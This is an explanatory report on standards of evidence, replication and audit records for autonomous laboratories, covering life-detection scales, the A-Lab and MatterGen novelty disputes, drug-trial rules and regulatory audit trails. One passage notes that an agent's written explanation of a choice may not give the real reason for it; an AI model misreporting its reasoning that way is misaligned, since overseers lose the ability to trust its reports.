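7. Independent observations confirm behaviour that the life hypothesis predicted.

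The scale lets a team announce an early result without overstating it. A chemist could use a similar scale for a new material, from an unexpected signal to a successful prediction of how the material behaves.

Green's team asked other astrobiologists to improve on the scale, and *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) sets out a new framework, with a protocol for reporting results. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) applies the workshop's five questions to another team's claim to have detected dimethyl sulfide, a gas that living things make on Earth, on the planet K2-18b.

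The team had reported the gas at 3.4σ, but *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) reports that independent re-analyses suggest noise, the instrument or modelling assumptions could have produced the signal. One group searched the planet's spectrum for 650 molecules and found many of them at 2.7σ or higher when it combined the instruments' data in one particular way. Searching for many molecules raises the same multiple testing problem as trying many recipes. The dispute is still about level 1 of the CoLD scale.

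Other critics object to the steps themselves. *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (Šekrst, 2026) reports a call to replace stepwise scales with probabilities. A level does not correspond to any particular odds, and the "all known" sources at level 4 may be a short list if few people have looked for them. *Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) keeps the scale but restates it in probabilistic terms. In this version, a second sign of life adds evidence only to the extent that a lifeless planet showing the first would be unlikely to show the second. If each sign appears independently on one lifeless planet in ten, both appear on one in a hundred, but if the same volcanic process produces both, the second adds almost nothing.

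### Limiting a claim to the evidence disclosed

The third scheme adjusts the claim to fit the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) discuss papers that call a highly capable AI model safe enough to release or below some threshold of danger. They argue that the field's most consequential claims are often the least reproducible, because companies withhold the test questions and scoring methods. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to make researchers list each safety claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

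In the first tier, the researchers publish everything needed to rerun the test, and the claim gets full support. In the second, publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the material and the claim gets strong but qualified support. In the third, even a confidential panel cannot see the material, so the claim may appear only as background and cannot justify releasing a model.

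An invented example has one claim in each tier. The first-tier claim is that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%. The second-tier claim, based on 2,400 secret prompts, is that the model gives too little help with weapons to cross a danger threshold. The third-tier claim is that the model was in use for ninety days without a serious incident.

The scheme is too new to have a track record. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections that they anticipated themselves, including that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. They reply to this one that if a company cannot show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. They also admit that confidential review would have to start with at most five papers per conference cycle.

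The principle would suit autonomous laboratories, which often have commercial or safety reasons for secrecy. A company that kept a catalyst's composition secret could let an outside panel examine it, or present the result as internal experience rather than as a finding. Disclosure lets others check a result, but even a fully public result may be wrong, and an improbable claim in the first tier still needs stronger evidence than a likely one.

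### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked how much of the discovery was Claude's, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen told the newspaper it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

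The announcement combines a claim about biology with a claim about an AI model, and the group's account affects them in opposite ways. Four years of work by another team would make the enzyme system more credible but less novel, and would weaken the evidence that Claude can make discoveries. Claude would have given the right answer if it had worked out the system for itself, and probably also if it had received the Copenhagen findings. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the correct answer provides almost no evidence about which happened.

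Only a record of the information the model had received, including its training data, the files it read and users' messages, could settle the question. Even careful experiments on the enzymes cannot settle it. "Helped to discover" is also vague enough that both accounts could be partly right.

A result can be good evidence of an AI system's ability without being new. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues mention a celebrated AI result that repeated a mechanism a human laboratory had already established but not published. If the system had no access to that work, it reasoned its way to a correct answer, which is impressive, but the biologists learned nothing new.

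Laboratories should state whether a result is new to the model, to the published literature or to everyone. The correction to the A-Lab paper made this distinction when it redefined "novel" as new to a prediction platform. A literature search cannot establish that a result is new to everyone, because it does not cover other people's unpublished notebooks, but it can support the more modest claim that the laboratory found no earlier report.

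### Objections to a sliding standard

Prior odds are partly a matter of opinion. Two referees could assign the same claim prior odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 99, and a laboratory that chose its own would have a reason to set them in its own favor. Cousins cites statisticians who hold that no objective Bayesian method exists for testing whether an effect is exactly zero.

Strong evidence makes much of this disagreement harmless. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the two referees end at odds of 2,500 to 1 and 101 to 1, so both accept the claim. With a ratio of 100, they end at 25 to 1 and about even, and the sensible response is to collect more evidence. If the laboratory reports the ratio, readers can apply their own prior odds. A uniform threshold does not avoid the problem, because it wrongly treats every claim as equally likely at the start.

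Laboratories that run many similar experiments can also use their own records to estimate the odds that a positive result will hold up. If 30 of the last 150 positive results held up when retested, the odds that the next one will are about 1 to 4. This method works for routine screening but not for a claim unlike any before it.

Uncertainty about false alarms is harder to deal with. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) shows that if astronomers assume nothing about how common life is or how often something else imitates it, only an extraordinarily large number of detections could favour life. Unlike astronomers, who have no lifeless copy of a planet to test, a laboratory can estimate its false positive rate by running blank samples. If 3,000 blanks produce no false positives, the rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. For a test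 that detects 80% of real effects, this gives a likelihood ratio of at least 800. Blanks do not reveal errors that arise only when the real ingredients are present, so the ratio is reliable only to the extent that the blanks match the samples.

Another worry is that strict standards penalize new ideas, since the most original claims usually seem the least likely at first. This may have happened in 1976, when an experiment on the Viking landers on Mars gave the result that its designers had expected from living microbes. Other instruments found no organic compounds, and most scientists settled on a chemical explanation. Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, maintained for decades that it had found life. Šekrst points out that later missions may have contaminated the planet, so nobody may be able to repeat the test on untouched soil.

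The best reply is that a result should have to meet the high threshold to be called a "discovery", but not to be published or followed up. Rosenfeld told experimenters to publish bumps below 5σ, as long as they understood that such a bump justified only repeating the experiment. The 3σ grade that Grosso and colleagues propose serves the same purpose. An original idea then gets attention early and full acceptance later. The delay still disadvantages whoever had the idea, particularly if they can't afford the extra experiments.

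A missed discovery also matters less when someone can look again. Arthur and colleagues would tolerate many missed signs of life on distant planets, because there are so many planets to check, but would be much more careful within the solar system. Most autonomous laboratories can make another batch, so a strict standard of evidence does little harm. When a laboratory is working with the last of a patient's tissue, a weak signal should be enough to stop the agent from using up what remains.

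## Independent replication

If the same machine makes and measures two batches, the second is a weak check on the first because the machine may repeat the same mistake. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that the field can now generate candidate discoveries faster than it can verify them. Verification is slow partly because the most useful checks need other people, other equipment, or both.

An independent replication repeats a finding with people and means that do not share the original's likely sources of error. Few replications fully meet that definition.

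### Four kinds of repeat

From least to most independent, the usual kinds are:

- Rerun: the same platform carries out the same procedure again. This exposes chance variation, such as a bubble in one well.
- Reanalysis: other people interpret the original raw data afresh. This exposes mistakes of interpretation, but not a badly made sample or a faulty instrument.
- Repeat elsewhere: another laboratory follows the same protocol with its own staff, instruments and reagents. This exposes local faults, such as a furnace that runs too hot, but not a flaw in the protocol.
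- Confirmation by a different method: another laboratory tests the same claim in another way, so a flaw in the original protocol is unlikely to affect the answer.

The order is only approximate, since a rerun can expose a chance error that a reanalysis would miss.

A chemist who diluted the dye by hand would have exposed Google's dilution error. A rerun would not have, and another laboratory with the same robot and settings would probably have missed it too.

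Scientists name these distinctions in different ways. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, call a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under identical conditions, reproducible if other laboratories get it under similar conditions, and robust if it holds under a wide range of conditions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, review 28 automated workflows. They record repeat tests separately from confirmation by a different physical assay, and do not count agreement with a computer model as physical confirmation. They also propose that laboratories report separate totals for actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims, which would make it harder to present high throughput as many discoveries.

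### Faults that every run shares

Suppose 4% of a laboratory's results are wrong on every run because of a shared fault, such as a wrong entry in the reference data. For the other 96%, suppose 6.25% of runs go wrong by chance. A single run is then wrong 10% of the time, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10.

If *s* is the share of results with a common fault and *e* is the rate of chance failure among the rest, the probability that all of *n* runs are wrong is:

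*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*ⁿ

For two runs this gives about 4.4%. If every failure were independent, it would be 1%. A third run lowers it only to 4.02%, and further reruns can't bring it below 4%. Because some pairs of runs disagree, the share of wrong results among the pairs that agree is slightly higher, at about 4.9%.

The calculation assumes that a result is either right or wrong, that a common fault always misleads, that chance failures in different runs are independent, and that two wrong runs agree with each other. The last assumption is pessimistic for measurements, because two chance errors rarely produce the same wrong number. Relaxing it would make reruns slightly more useful but would not change the 4%.

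A second laboratory catches more errors than a rerun does, even if it is no more careful than the first. If each laboratory gets 10% of results wrong and they share no faults, both are wrong 1% of the time. If 1% of results carry a fault that affects both laboratories, both are wrong about 1.8% of the time, still less than half the error rate that remains after a rerun.

These percentages are illustrative. A laboratory can estimate its rate of chance failure from reruns, but it can learn the rate of common faults only from checks that are more independent. Even two cloud laboratories in different countries might use the same cell line, reference database, analysis software and AI model, so a mistake in any of those could mislead both.

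### The A-Lab's claim and its critics

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Researchers give the lab target compounds that calculations predict to be stable, and software trained on published syntheses proposes up to five recipes for each. Robots weigh, mix and heat the ingredients, grind the product and measure its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then identifies the compounds present. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, another algorithm proposes a new recipe.

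The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and a government archive still holds the first abstract under that title. The abstract claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71% and more than two new materials a day.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, including two that the A-Lab had obtained only with human help, and concluded that none was new. They had no access to the original measurements, so they reconstructed the diffraction patterns from the published graphs and looked for combinations of known compounds that explained the peaks equally well or better. They acknowledge that their data were poorer than the originals and do not call their interpretations definitive.

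Most of the dispute is about order in crystals. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own places, while in a disordered one, two kinds share the same places at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. The Materials Project, the database from which the A-Lab drew its targets, contains only ordered structures. If chemists know a material only in its disordered form, the database can therefore list an ordered version as a predicted material that nobody has yet made.

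For example, one of the claimed compounds was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Its predicted diffraction pattern was almost identical to that of a disordered material known since the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with that material plus some tin oxide.

The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 materials as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of these 36, and many had more than one.

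| Error | Compounds affected | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 | Reanalysis |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Reanalysis that compares the two structures |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | Reanalysis for some; a different method for the rest |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 | A search of databases and papers |

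Reanalysing the X-ray data can show whether the atoms are ordered for some combinations of elements but not others. An ordered oxide of zinc, nickel and antimony should have a very strong peak at 17.9°. This peak is much weaker in the A-Lab's pattern, so the X-ray data alone count against the claim of order. But iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern of an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron looks nearly the same whether or not the atoms are ordered. Testing for order in that oxide requires another technique, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that X-rays cannot.

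A rerun would not have caught any of the four errors, because the robots would have made the same powder and the software would have misread it the same way. Repeating the work at another laboratory would have helped only if that laboratory also interpreted the pattern independently. For a compound that somebody had already reported, a perfect replication would have strengthened confidence in the result without correcting the false claim of novelty.

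Leeman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to software that checked whether the target could explain the pattern, but did not check thoroughly enough whether known materials could. An autonomous laboratory could correct this without a second laboratory by requiring a check against known compounds before any claim of a new one.

### The A-Lab correction

The correction came in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and referees reviewed the reanalysis.

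| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Claim of novelty | Novel compounds | New to the platform |

X-ray diffraction cannot distinguish the target from other known materials for the four inconclusive compounds, so only a different method could resolve those cases. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the compound in the training data. Finding it required checking the list of targets against that data.

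The corrected total of 36 equals the number of full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined, but the two sets are different. Leeman and colleagues' set includes two compounds made with human help and the oxide that the correction later removed.

The correction also does not refute the critique, because the two groups use different tests of success. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. By that standard, a disordered material chemists have known for decades can count as a success. The A-Lab may therefore have made most of its targets, as its creators say, without discovering anything, as its critics say. Synthesizing the targets is useful for manufacturing predicted materials, but it is much less significant than the original claim.

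Neither group made any of the compounds again. All the progress came from reanalysis, and the critics did theirs with graphs from the paper's supplement. They submitted their critique about two months after the A-Lab paper appeared. The text of the PubMed Central copy has been corrected, but a one-line summary above it still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, so an agent that reads only summaries would learn the wrong number.

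A similar dispute concerns MatterGen, a Microsoft AI model that proposes new materials. In January 2025 its developers announced that they had made a disordered form of one material it proposed, an oxide with two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, matches this material to a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's reference data. The automatic novelty check apparently missed the match because crystallographers can describe one structure with different sets of coordinates.

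Reanalysis of published data can show that an interpretation is doubtful without establishing the right one. Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray data and got a composition of 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, where the developers had reported one third tantalum and two thirds chromium. The developers' fit had treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible. But Juelsholt warns that his own figure may also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument, and he suggests measuring the sample again.

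His figures don't fully support his claim that the material is identical to the known one, since the known compound has equal amounts of the two metals. His better argument is that both belong to a continuous series of mixtures that chemists already knew. Whether a new mixture in that series counts as a new material depends on the definition, so further experiments wouldn't resolve it.

### Robots that repeat other people's experiments

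Roper and colleagues used the robot scientist Eve to test published claims that a drug changed the activity of a gene in breast cancer. Software searched 12,260 papers for such claims, and the researchers selected 74 of high biomedical interest. Two teams then used Eve to test these on two common breast cancer cell lines. They found statistically significant evidence of repeatability for 43 claims (58%) and of reproducibility or robustness for 22 (30%).

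The other 52 statements may still be true, because an experiment can miss a real effect, and a single sentence taken from a paper often omits the dose, timing or cell type. Eve was a largely independent check on the original papers, since it had different operators, equipment and cells. The two teams were less independent of each other, because any fault in Eve would have affected both.

The main alternative is to hire a laboratory. *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research* (2017) explains that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology used commercial contract laboratories because they have the necessary skills and no stake in the result. The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but had completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers when it ended in 2021, at an average cost of about $53,000 per experiment. None of the 193 experiments was described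 fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. Autonomous laboratories should describe their experiments better, provided they keep and share complete run records.

Running a campaign in several laboratories does not by itself replicate its results. In 2024 Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, Han Hao and colleagues reported in *Science* that five laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia had jointly searched for organic laser molecules and found 21 with outstanding performance. One AI planner coordinated the work. The laboratories contributed different steps and needed each other's materials, so an early error could have passed from one laboratory to the next. But the collaboration also made a larger quantity of one of the best molecules and tested it in a thin-film device, which is a form of confirmation by a different method.

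In another 2024 study, Jiaru Bai and colleagues connected robots in Cambridge and Singapore that worked on the same reaction and shared their results. In three days, the robots mapped the trade-off between the reaction's cost and its yield. This setup could easily include replication if the planner sent a few of the same conditions to both robots. But a planner designed only to find the best result would seldom do this, because a duplicate rarely improves on the best result so far. People would therefore have to reserve some of the experiments for replication.

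### Choosing what to replicate

No laboratory can independently replicate everything it finds. Peder Isager and colleagues, who study research methods in psychology, propose choosing which claims to replicate by weighing each claim's replication value against the cost of replicating it. Replication value rises with a claim's importance and with uncertainty about it. An important claim that is already well established has a low replication value, and so does a doubtful claim that nobody will use.

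Importance here is close to claim significance. The argument for requiring stronger evidence for improbable claims also applies to replication, but replication value takes cost into account as well. Suppose a rerun costs $1,000 and a fully independent replication costs $50,000. With the illustrative error rates above, the chance that the original result is wrong and the check exposes it is 5.6% for a rerun and 9% for an independent replication. The extra 3.4 percentage points cost $49,000, so independent replication is the better choice if acting on a wrong claim would cost more than about $1.5 million. This ignores the cost of settling disagreements, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

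Some claims are tested through ordinary use. If AutoDNA's improved reaction does not work, the next chemist who uses it will soon notice and will lose a day's work. If a material is wrongly claimed to be safe in a medical implant, the error will take longer to discover and do more harm, so the claim should be replicated before anyone uses the material.

When a laboratory has thousands of results too minor to replicate individually, it can have a random sample independently replicated. If three of 30 results failed, the estimated failure rate for the whole set would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. Reruns on the same platform could not provide this estimate.

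### Who should pay

A laboratory that repeats another's work usually spends its own money and gets little credit, while the benefit goes to everyone who would otherwise have relied on a false claim.

Reruns and a first reanalysis are cheap enough to include in every campaign's budget. A company that wants to sell a product based on a finding should pay for independent replication, but should not choose the laboratory or control whether the result is published. A public funder can reasonably pay when a finding is useful to many people and belongs to no one. The Dutch Research Council set aside €3 million for replication studies in 2016, and the NIH now has a programme that pays contract laboratories to repeat selected experiments. These sums are small compared with what these funders spend on new research.

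The chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses*, founded in 1921, publishes a procedure only after chemists in an editor's laboratory have repeated it. This works because the journal publishes few procedures and its editors run laboratories. For a paper reporting 41 new compounds, a journal editor could pick three at random and ask for their syntheses to be repeated.

Companies may object that paying for replication gives an advantage to competitors who skip it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues observe that several of the best-funded companies in autonomous science have released little peer-reviewed validation. Investors and customers could demand such validation, but they often want speed as much as the companies do. A funder or regulator can remove the advantage of skipping replication by making it a condition for everyone.

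### How many trials a drug needs

Medicine is one of the few fields where the law has required something like replication. Since 1962 US law has required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of a new drug, and the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug, the chance that both will is 1 in 1,600.

That figure accounts only for chance. Repeated trials can also share a fault, just as wells can. In 1998 guidance, the FDA noted that an exact repeat of a trial can leave the conclusion exposed to any bias in the design, and that two trials of different design can be more convincing.

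A 1997 amendment lets the FDA accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, and the agency has since approved many drugs on that basis, especially for cancer and rare diseases. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official at the agency, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. They argued that modern trials and a better understanding of biology make a routine second trial unnecessary. The statute did not change, and the FDA can still ask for two trials.

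A single trial can match the one-in-1,600 standard if it is large enough and uses a stricter significance threshold. But it cannot reveal a fault in its own design, so the confirmatory evidence matters more. This evidence can include laboratory data on how the drug works, which an autonomous laboratory might supply. If the same laboratory, model and assay also selected the drug, the data would share their faults and confirm little. In that case, the sponsor should have another laboratory test the mechanism by a different method.

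### When repeating the experiment is dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The claim was highly significant because it suggested that the virus could start a human pandemic. A US advisory board at first recommended that the journals leave out key details, partly for fear of misuse, but both papers appeared in full in 2012. A full replication would have required another laboratory to make the same kind of virus, adding another place from which it could escape.

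The cost of a replication should include its expected harm. If a repeat had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident, this would add $100,000 to the cost. This calculation is a poor basis for going ahead when nobody can estimate either number confidently and the worst outcome is a pandemic. Under the July 2026 White House policy, some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all, and a repeat should not be exempt merely because someone has already done the experiment.

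Less dangerous checks can still test part of the claim. Outside experts can reanalyse the raw data confidentially, much like the panels that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for AI safety claims. They can also retest stored samples that the original laboratory has made harmless. If that laboratory already has permission for another run, independent observers can attend it, which adds little hazard. Another team can test the proposed mechanism in a harmless relative of the organism. A chemist can check an explosive reaction with a few milligrams behind a shield, although the result may not hold for larger amounts.

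None of these checks is as convincing as a full replication, so scientists should limit their claims to what the checks have tested. If the checks support a mechanism only in a harmless virus, scientists can report that result and leave open whether the mechanism works in the dangerous one.

People can often act on a warning before anyone has confirmed it. If an agent reports that two reagents explode when mixed, the laboratory can ban the mixture at once, because a mistaken ban rules out only one recipe and someone could lose a hand repeating the experiment. If an agent reports that a suspected explosive is harmless, the laboratory should keep its precautions until small, shielded tests support the report.

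Automation makes it harder to replicate hazardous work safely, because a protocol that one robot can send to another can spread a dangerous capability as quickly as it lets others replicate a finding. For hazardous work, the laboratory should release the executable protocol only to a replicator that the biosafety committee or regulator has approved. If no approved laboratory can repeat the work safely, the claim should stay unconfirmed.

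## Reports and audits

When a replication fails, finding out which laboratory was wrong and why usually depends on what each laboratory recorded at the time. The record is everything a laboratory keeps about a run, including failures and abandoned plans. A published report contains what scientists select from the record for their readers. After an accident, the laboratory sends an incident report to an authority, often within hours. In an audit, someone who did not do the work compares these documents with each other and with the laboratory itself.

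For example, an auditor with the record of the GPT-5 and Ginkgo project could settle its conflicting recipe totals by counting the plates.

### The record of one run

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that scientists who want an agent's work to be reproducible should preserve the whole run as well as its result. Their list of what to keep translates into six parts:

| Part | What it should hold |
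|---|---|
| Plan | The objective, the limits, and every version of the plan, including rejected ones |
| Tool calls | Each command, the device's reply, and the time of both |
| Data | Raw readings with their units and calibration, and a note of anything the software discarded |
| Versions | The AI model and its settings, the instructions and documents it received, and the analysis software |
| Approvals | Who approved what, what they saw, and any override |
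| Outcome | The result, or the reason the run failed or stopped, and any recovery |

Changes to a language model's version are easy to overlook, because the company that runs the model can replace it without the laboratory noticing. Discarded data matter most at fast detectors, which filter their readings before storing them. Nobody can recover the discarded readings, so the laboratory should record what the filter removed and why.

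Commercial products already log an agent's instructions and tool calls. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think the open question is what the log must contain to be scientifically adequate. Common formats would help, but NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem*, last updated in September 2025, describes data standards for autonomous laboratories as still in development.

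Even a complete log of commands records only what the software ordered. At Google, the log would have shown the right volume for every dilution, but only a video showed where the pipette tips were. An agent's written explanation of a choice also needs to be read with caution, because the model generates that text too and it may not give the real reason.

### Tracing a wrong result

Suppose a self-driving chemistry laboratory reports that a catalyst gives its best yield, 90%, at 80 °C. A second laboratory follows the protocol and gets 65%. The first laboratory then works backward through its record:

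1. The outcome leads to one run and its raw measurements. A chemist recalculates the yield by hand and also gets 90%, so the analysis software is not at fault.
2. The tool calls show that the agent requested 80 °C and that the heater reported reaching it.
3. The data show that the heater was using a calibration from January. According to the maintenance log, a technician replaced its temperature probe in March.
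4. A technician checks the heater with a reference thermometer and finds that it is at 92 °C when it reports 80 °C.

The catalyst does give 90%, but at 92 °C. A search of the record finds 140 runs on the same heater since March, and the laboratory has to correct the recorded temperature of each. The agent chose another 60 runs, on a different heater, based on the faulty results. Their measurements are sound, but the agent was searching around the wrong temperature and may have missed better conditions.

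If the record had held only the requested temperatures, the laboratory would have had two conflicting yields and no obvious place to look.

### A design for auditable laboratories

In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (October 2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues proposed a record detailed enough for this kind of tracing. Their design logs each action as a chain of events: the agent's proposal, the safety check's decision, the command to the device, the device's acknowledgement, and completion. If the action fails, the log also includes any step taken to compensate for it. Each event is recorded with the numbers of the events that led to it, so an auditor can follow the chain in either direction.

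The links are necessary because the clocks of different devices show different times. If a heater's clock runs three seconds ahead of a pump's, a log sorted by time can put an effect before its cause. The design therefore also records the difference between the clocks. The software sends a command only after it has stored the proposal and the safety decision.

A run that fails or stops early gets a label for the first thing that went wrong: a bad proposal from the model, an invalid command, an unavailable resource, a device fault, or a safety block. This prevents a laboratory from counting a dangerous command as a device fault when the safety check blocked it. A separate label marks any run that nobody can reconstruct from its record.

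But the run with the miscalibrated heater would get none of these labels, because every device reported success and the run finished normally. Auditors therefore have to examine successful runs as well as failures.

The paper presents an architecture without results. Zhang and colleagues have built control software that stores commands, device events and the raw bytes sent to and from instruments. They have not yet built or tested the full chain of linked events, trained the AI model that would propose actions, or collected any safety statistics. (The design's safety check is called Safe-SDL, like the framework of February 2026, but works differently.)

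They also acknowledge that the present log is not secure against someone with administrator access. The software only adds entries, but an administrator could bypass it and edit the database. A common remedy is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an entry then invalidates its fingerprint and every later one. The administrator could still recalculate all of these fingerprints, so the laboratory should send the latest one to an outside party every day.

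### What to publish

Readers need much less than the full record, but they need more than the best result. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, score laboratory robots on adaptability, dexterity, perception and the complexity of their tasks. Alongside the scores, they want every study of an autonomous laboratory to report at least:

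- the error rate of each step;
- the variation within a run and between runs;
- the ways the system failed, and whether it recovered;
- the complete origin of the data and protocols, in a form that lets another laboratory repeat the work.

Error rates for each step are useful because even small ones add up over a long run. If each of the 9,365 machine steps in AutoDNA's 2025 demonstration had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, only about 39% of runs that long would have no errors. A laboratory that often finishes such runs must either have a lower error rate or recover well from errors, and readers can't tell which unless it reports both.

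If copies of a recipe on one plate differ by 3%, but the same recipe differs by 10% from day to day, a 5% improvement on a single plate may be due only to the day of the run.

Lab Manager's *Do AI-Driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* describes an earlier proposal with seven measures: degree of autonomy, operating time without intervention, speed, precision, material use, the range of conditions the system can explore, and how efficiently it finds good ones. These measures are useful for choosing a platform, but the ADePT list is better for deciding whether to believe a result because it covers failures and the origin of the data. Laboratories can still publish without following either proposal.

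### Journals' rules on disclosing AI use

Many journals require scientists to disclose their use of AI, but Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite evidence that scientists widely ignore these rules. In a 2025 preprint, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI. AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. They also examined the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed any use of AI.

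That is 0.1% of the papers, but many of the others presumably had nothing to disclose. If one paper in ten had used AI, about 1% of those that should have disclosed it did. Estimates of AI use in writing rely on vocabulary patterns, which work better for thousands of papers than for a single one.

The study concerns writing, and failing to disclose a language edit matters much less than failing to disclose that an agent chose the experiments. Still, it shows that journals can expect little from a rule that relies on scientists to report themselves. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that software should record AI contributions automatically. An autonomous laboratory can readily do this because its run record already shows which model chose each experiment and which person approved it. A journal could ask for that part of the record with the manuscript.

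### Audit trails in regulated work

Laboratories that produce evidence for drug regulators already have binding rules on electronic records. In the US, these are in Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997 and covers records that other FDA rules require. Systems must be able to detect altered records, admit only authorised people, and keep "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails", which log who created, changed or deleted a record, and when (eCFR). Changes must not obscure earlier information (Government Publishing Office, 2014).

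Part 11 would cover the cancer drug assay if the results went into an FDA application under rules that require such records, but it would not cover most exploratory research. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the FDA also chooses not to enforce some of Part 11's requirements in certain circumstances.

The clause refers to "operator entries and actions", and in 1997 an operator was a person at a keyboard. If an agent logs in with a scientist's password, the audit trail will list the agent's changes as hers, even though she never saw them. The agent should therefore have its own account, linked to whoever authorised it.

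The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Its current version took effect in 2011, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025). Under Annex 11, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, whether to keep an audit trail, and should document the reason for each change or deletion of important data. Part 11's audit trail clause does not require reasons, although some other FDA rules do. A recorded reason is particularly useful when an agent has rejected a reading as an outlier.

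European regulators are revising Annex 11 and adding an Annex 22 on AI. The new Annex 11 would strengthen controls including audit trails, according to the *Joint Stakeholders Consultation on the Revision of Chapter 4* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the drafting group still had to review about 2,900 comments on the new Annex 11 in detail. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a summary of the European Medicines Agency's work plan, gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for both annexes.

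Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The draft says generative AI should not be used where it directly affects patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. That would rule out using a language model to decide whether a batch of medicine passes its tests, but not to search for new drugs. The article reports that many commenters objected to a categorical ban and preferred risk-based controls, so the final text may differ.

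The draft also applies to the people who review an AI model's output. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. This condition seems sensible because reviewers often accept bad suggestions.

The EU has already moved from guidance to law on the manufacture of veterinary medicines. The rules, which include an annex on computerised systems and data integrity, have applied since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

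### Incidents and near misses

US rules on reporting accidents mostly depend on how bad the outcome was:

| Rule | What the laboratory must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, 29 CFR 1904.39 | An employee's death | 8 hours |
| OSHA, 29 CFR 1904.39 | An employee's admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| Chemical Safety Board, 40 CFR Part 1604 | A chemical release into the air that causes death, serious injury or at least $1 million of property damage | 8 hours |
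| Federal law on hazardous releases | A release above a set quantity, such as 10 pounds (4.5 kg) of chlorine | Immediately |
| NIH guidelines | A clear exposure to engineered organisms at biosafety level 2, or even a possible one at level 3 | Immediately |
| Select agent rules | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin | Immediately |

The NIH guidelines also require institutions to report other significant problems within 30 days. Reporting requirements have gaps even for serious injuries. OSHA's rules protect employees, so they may not cover a student the university does not pay. Federal OSHA does not cover state universities, and some states have no equivalent of their own.

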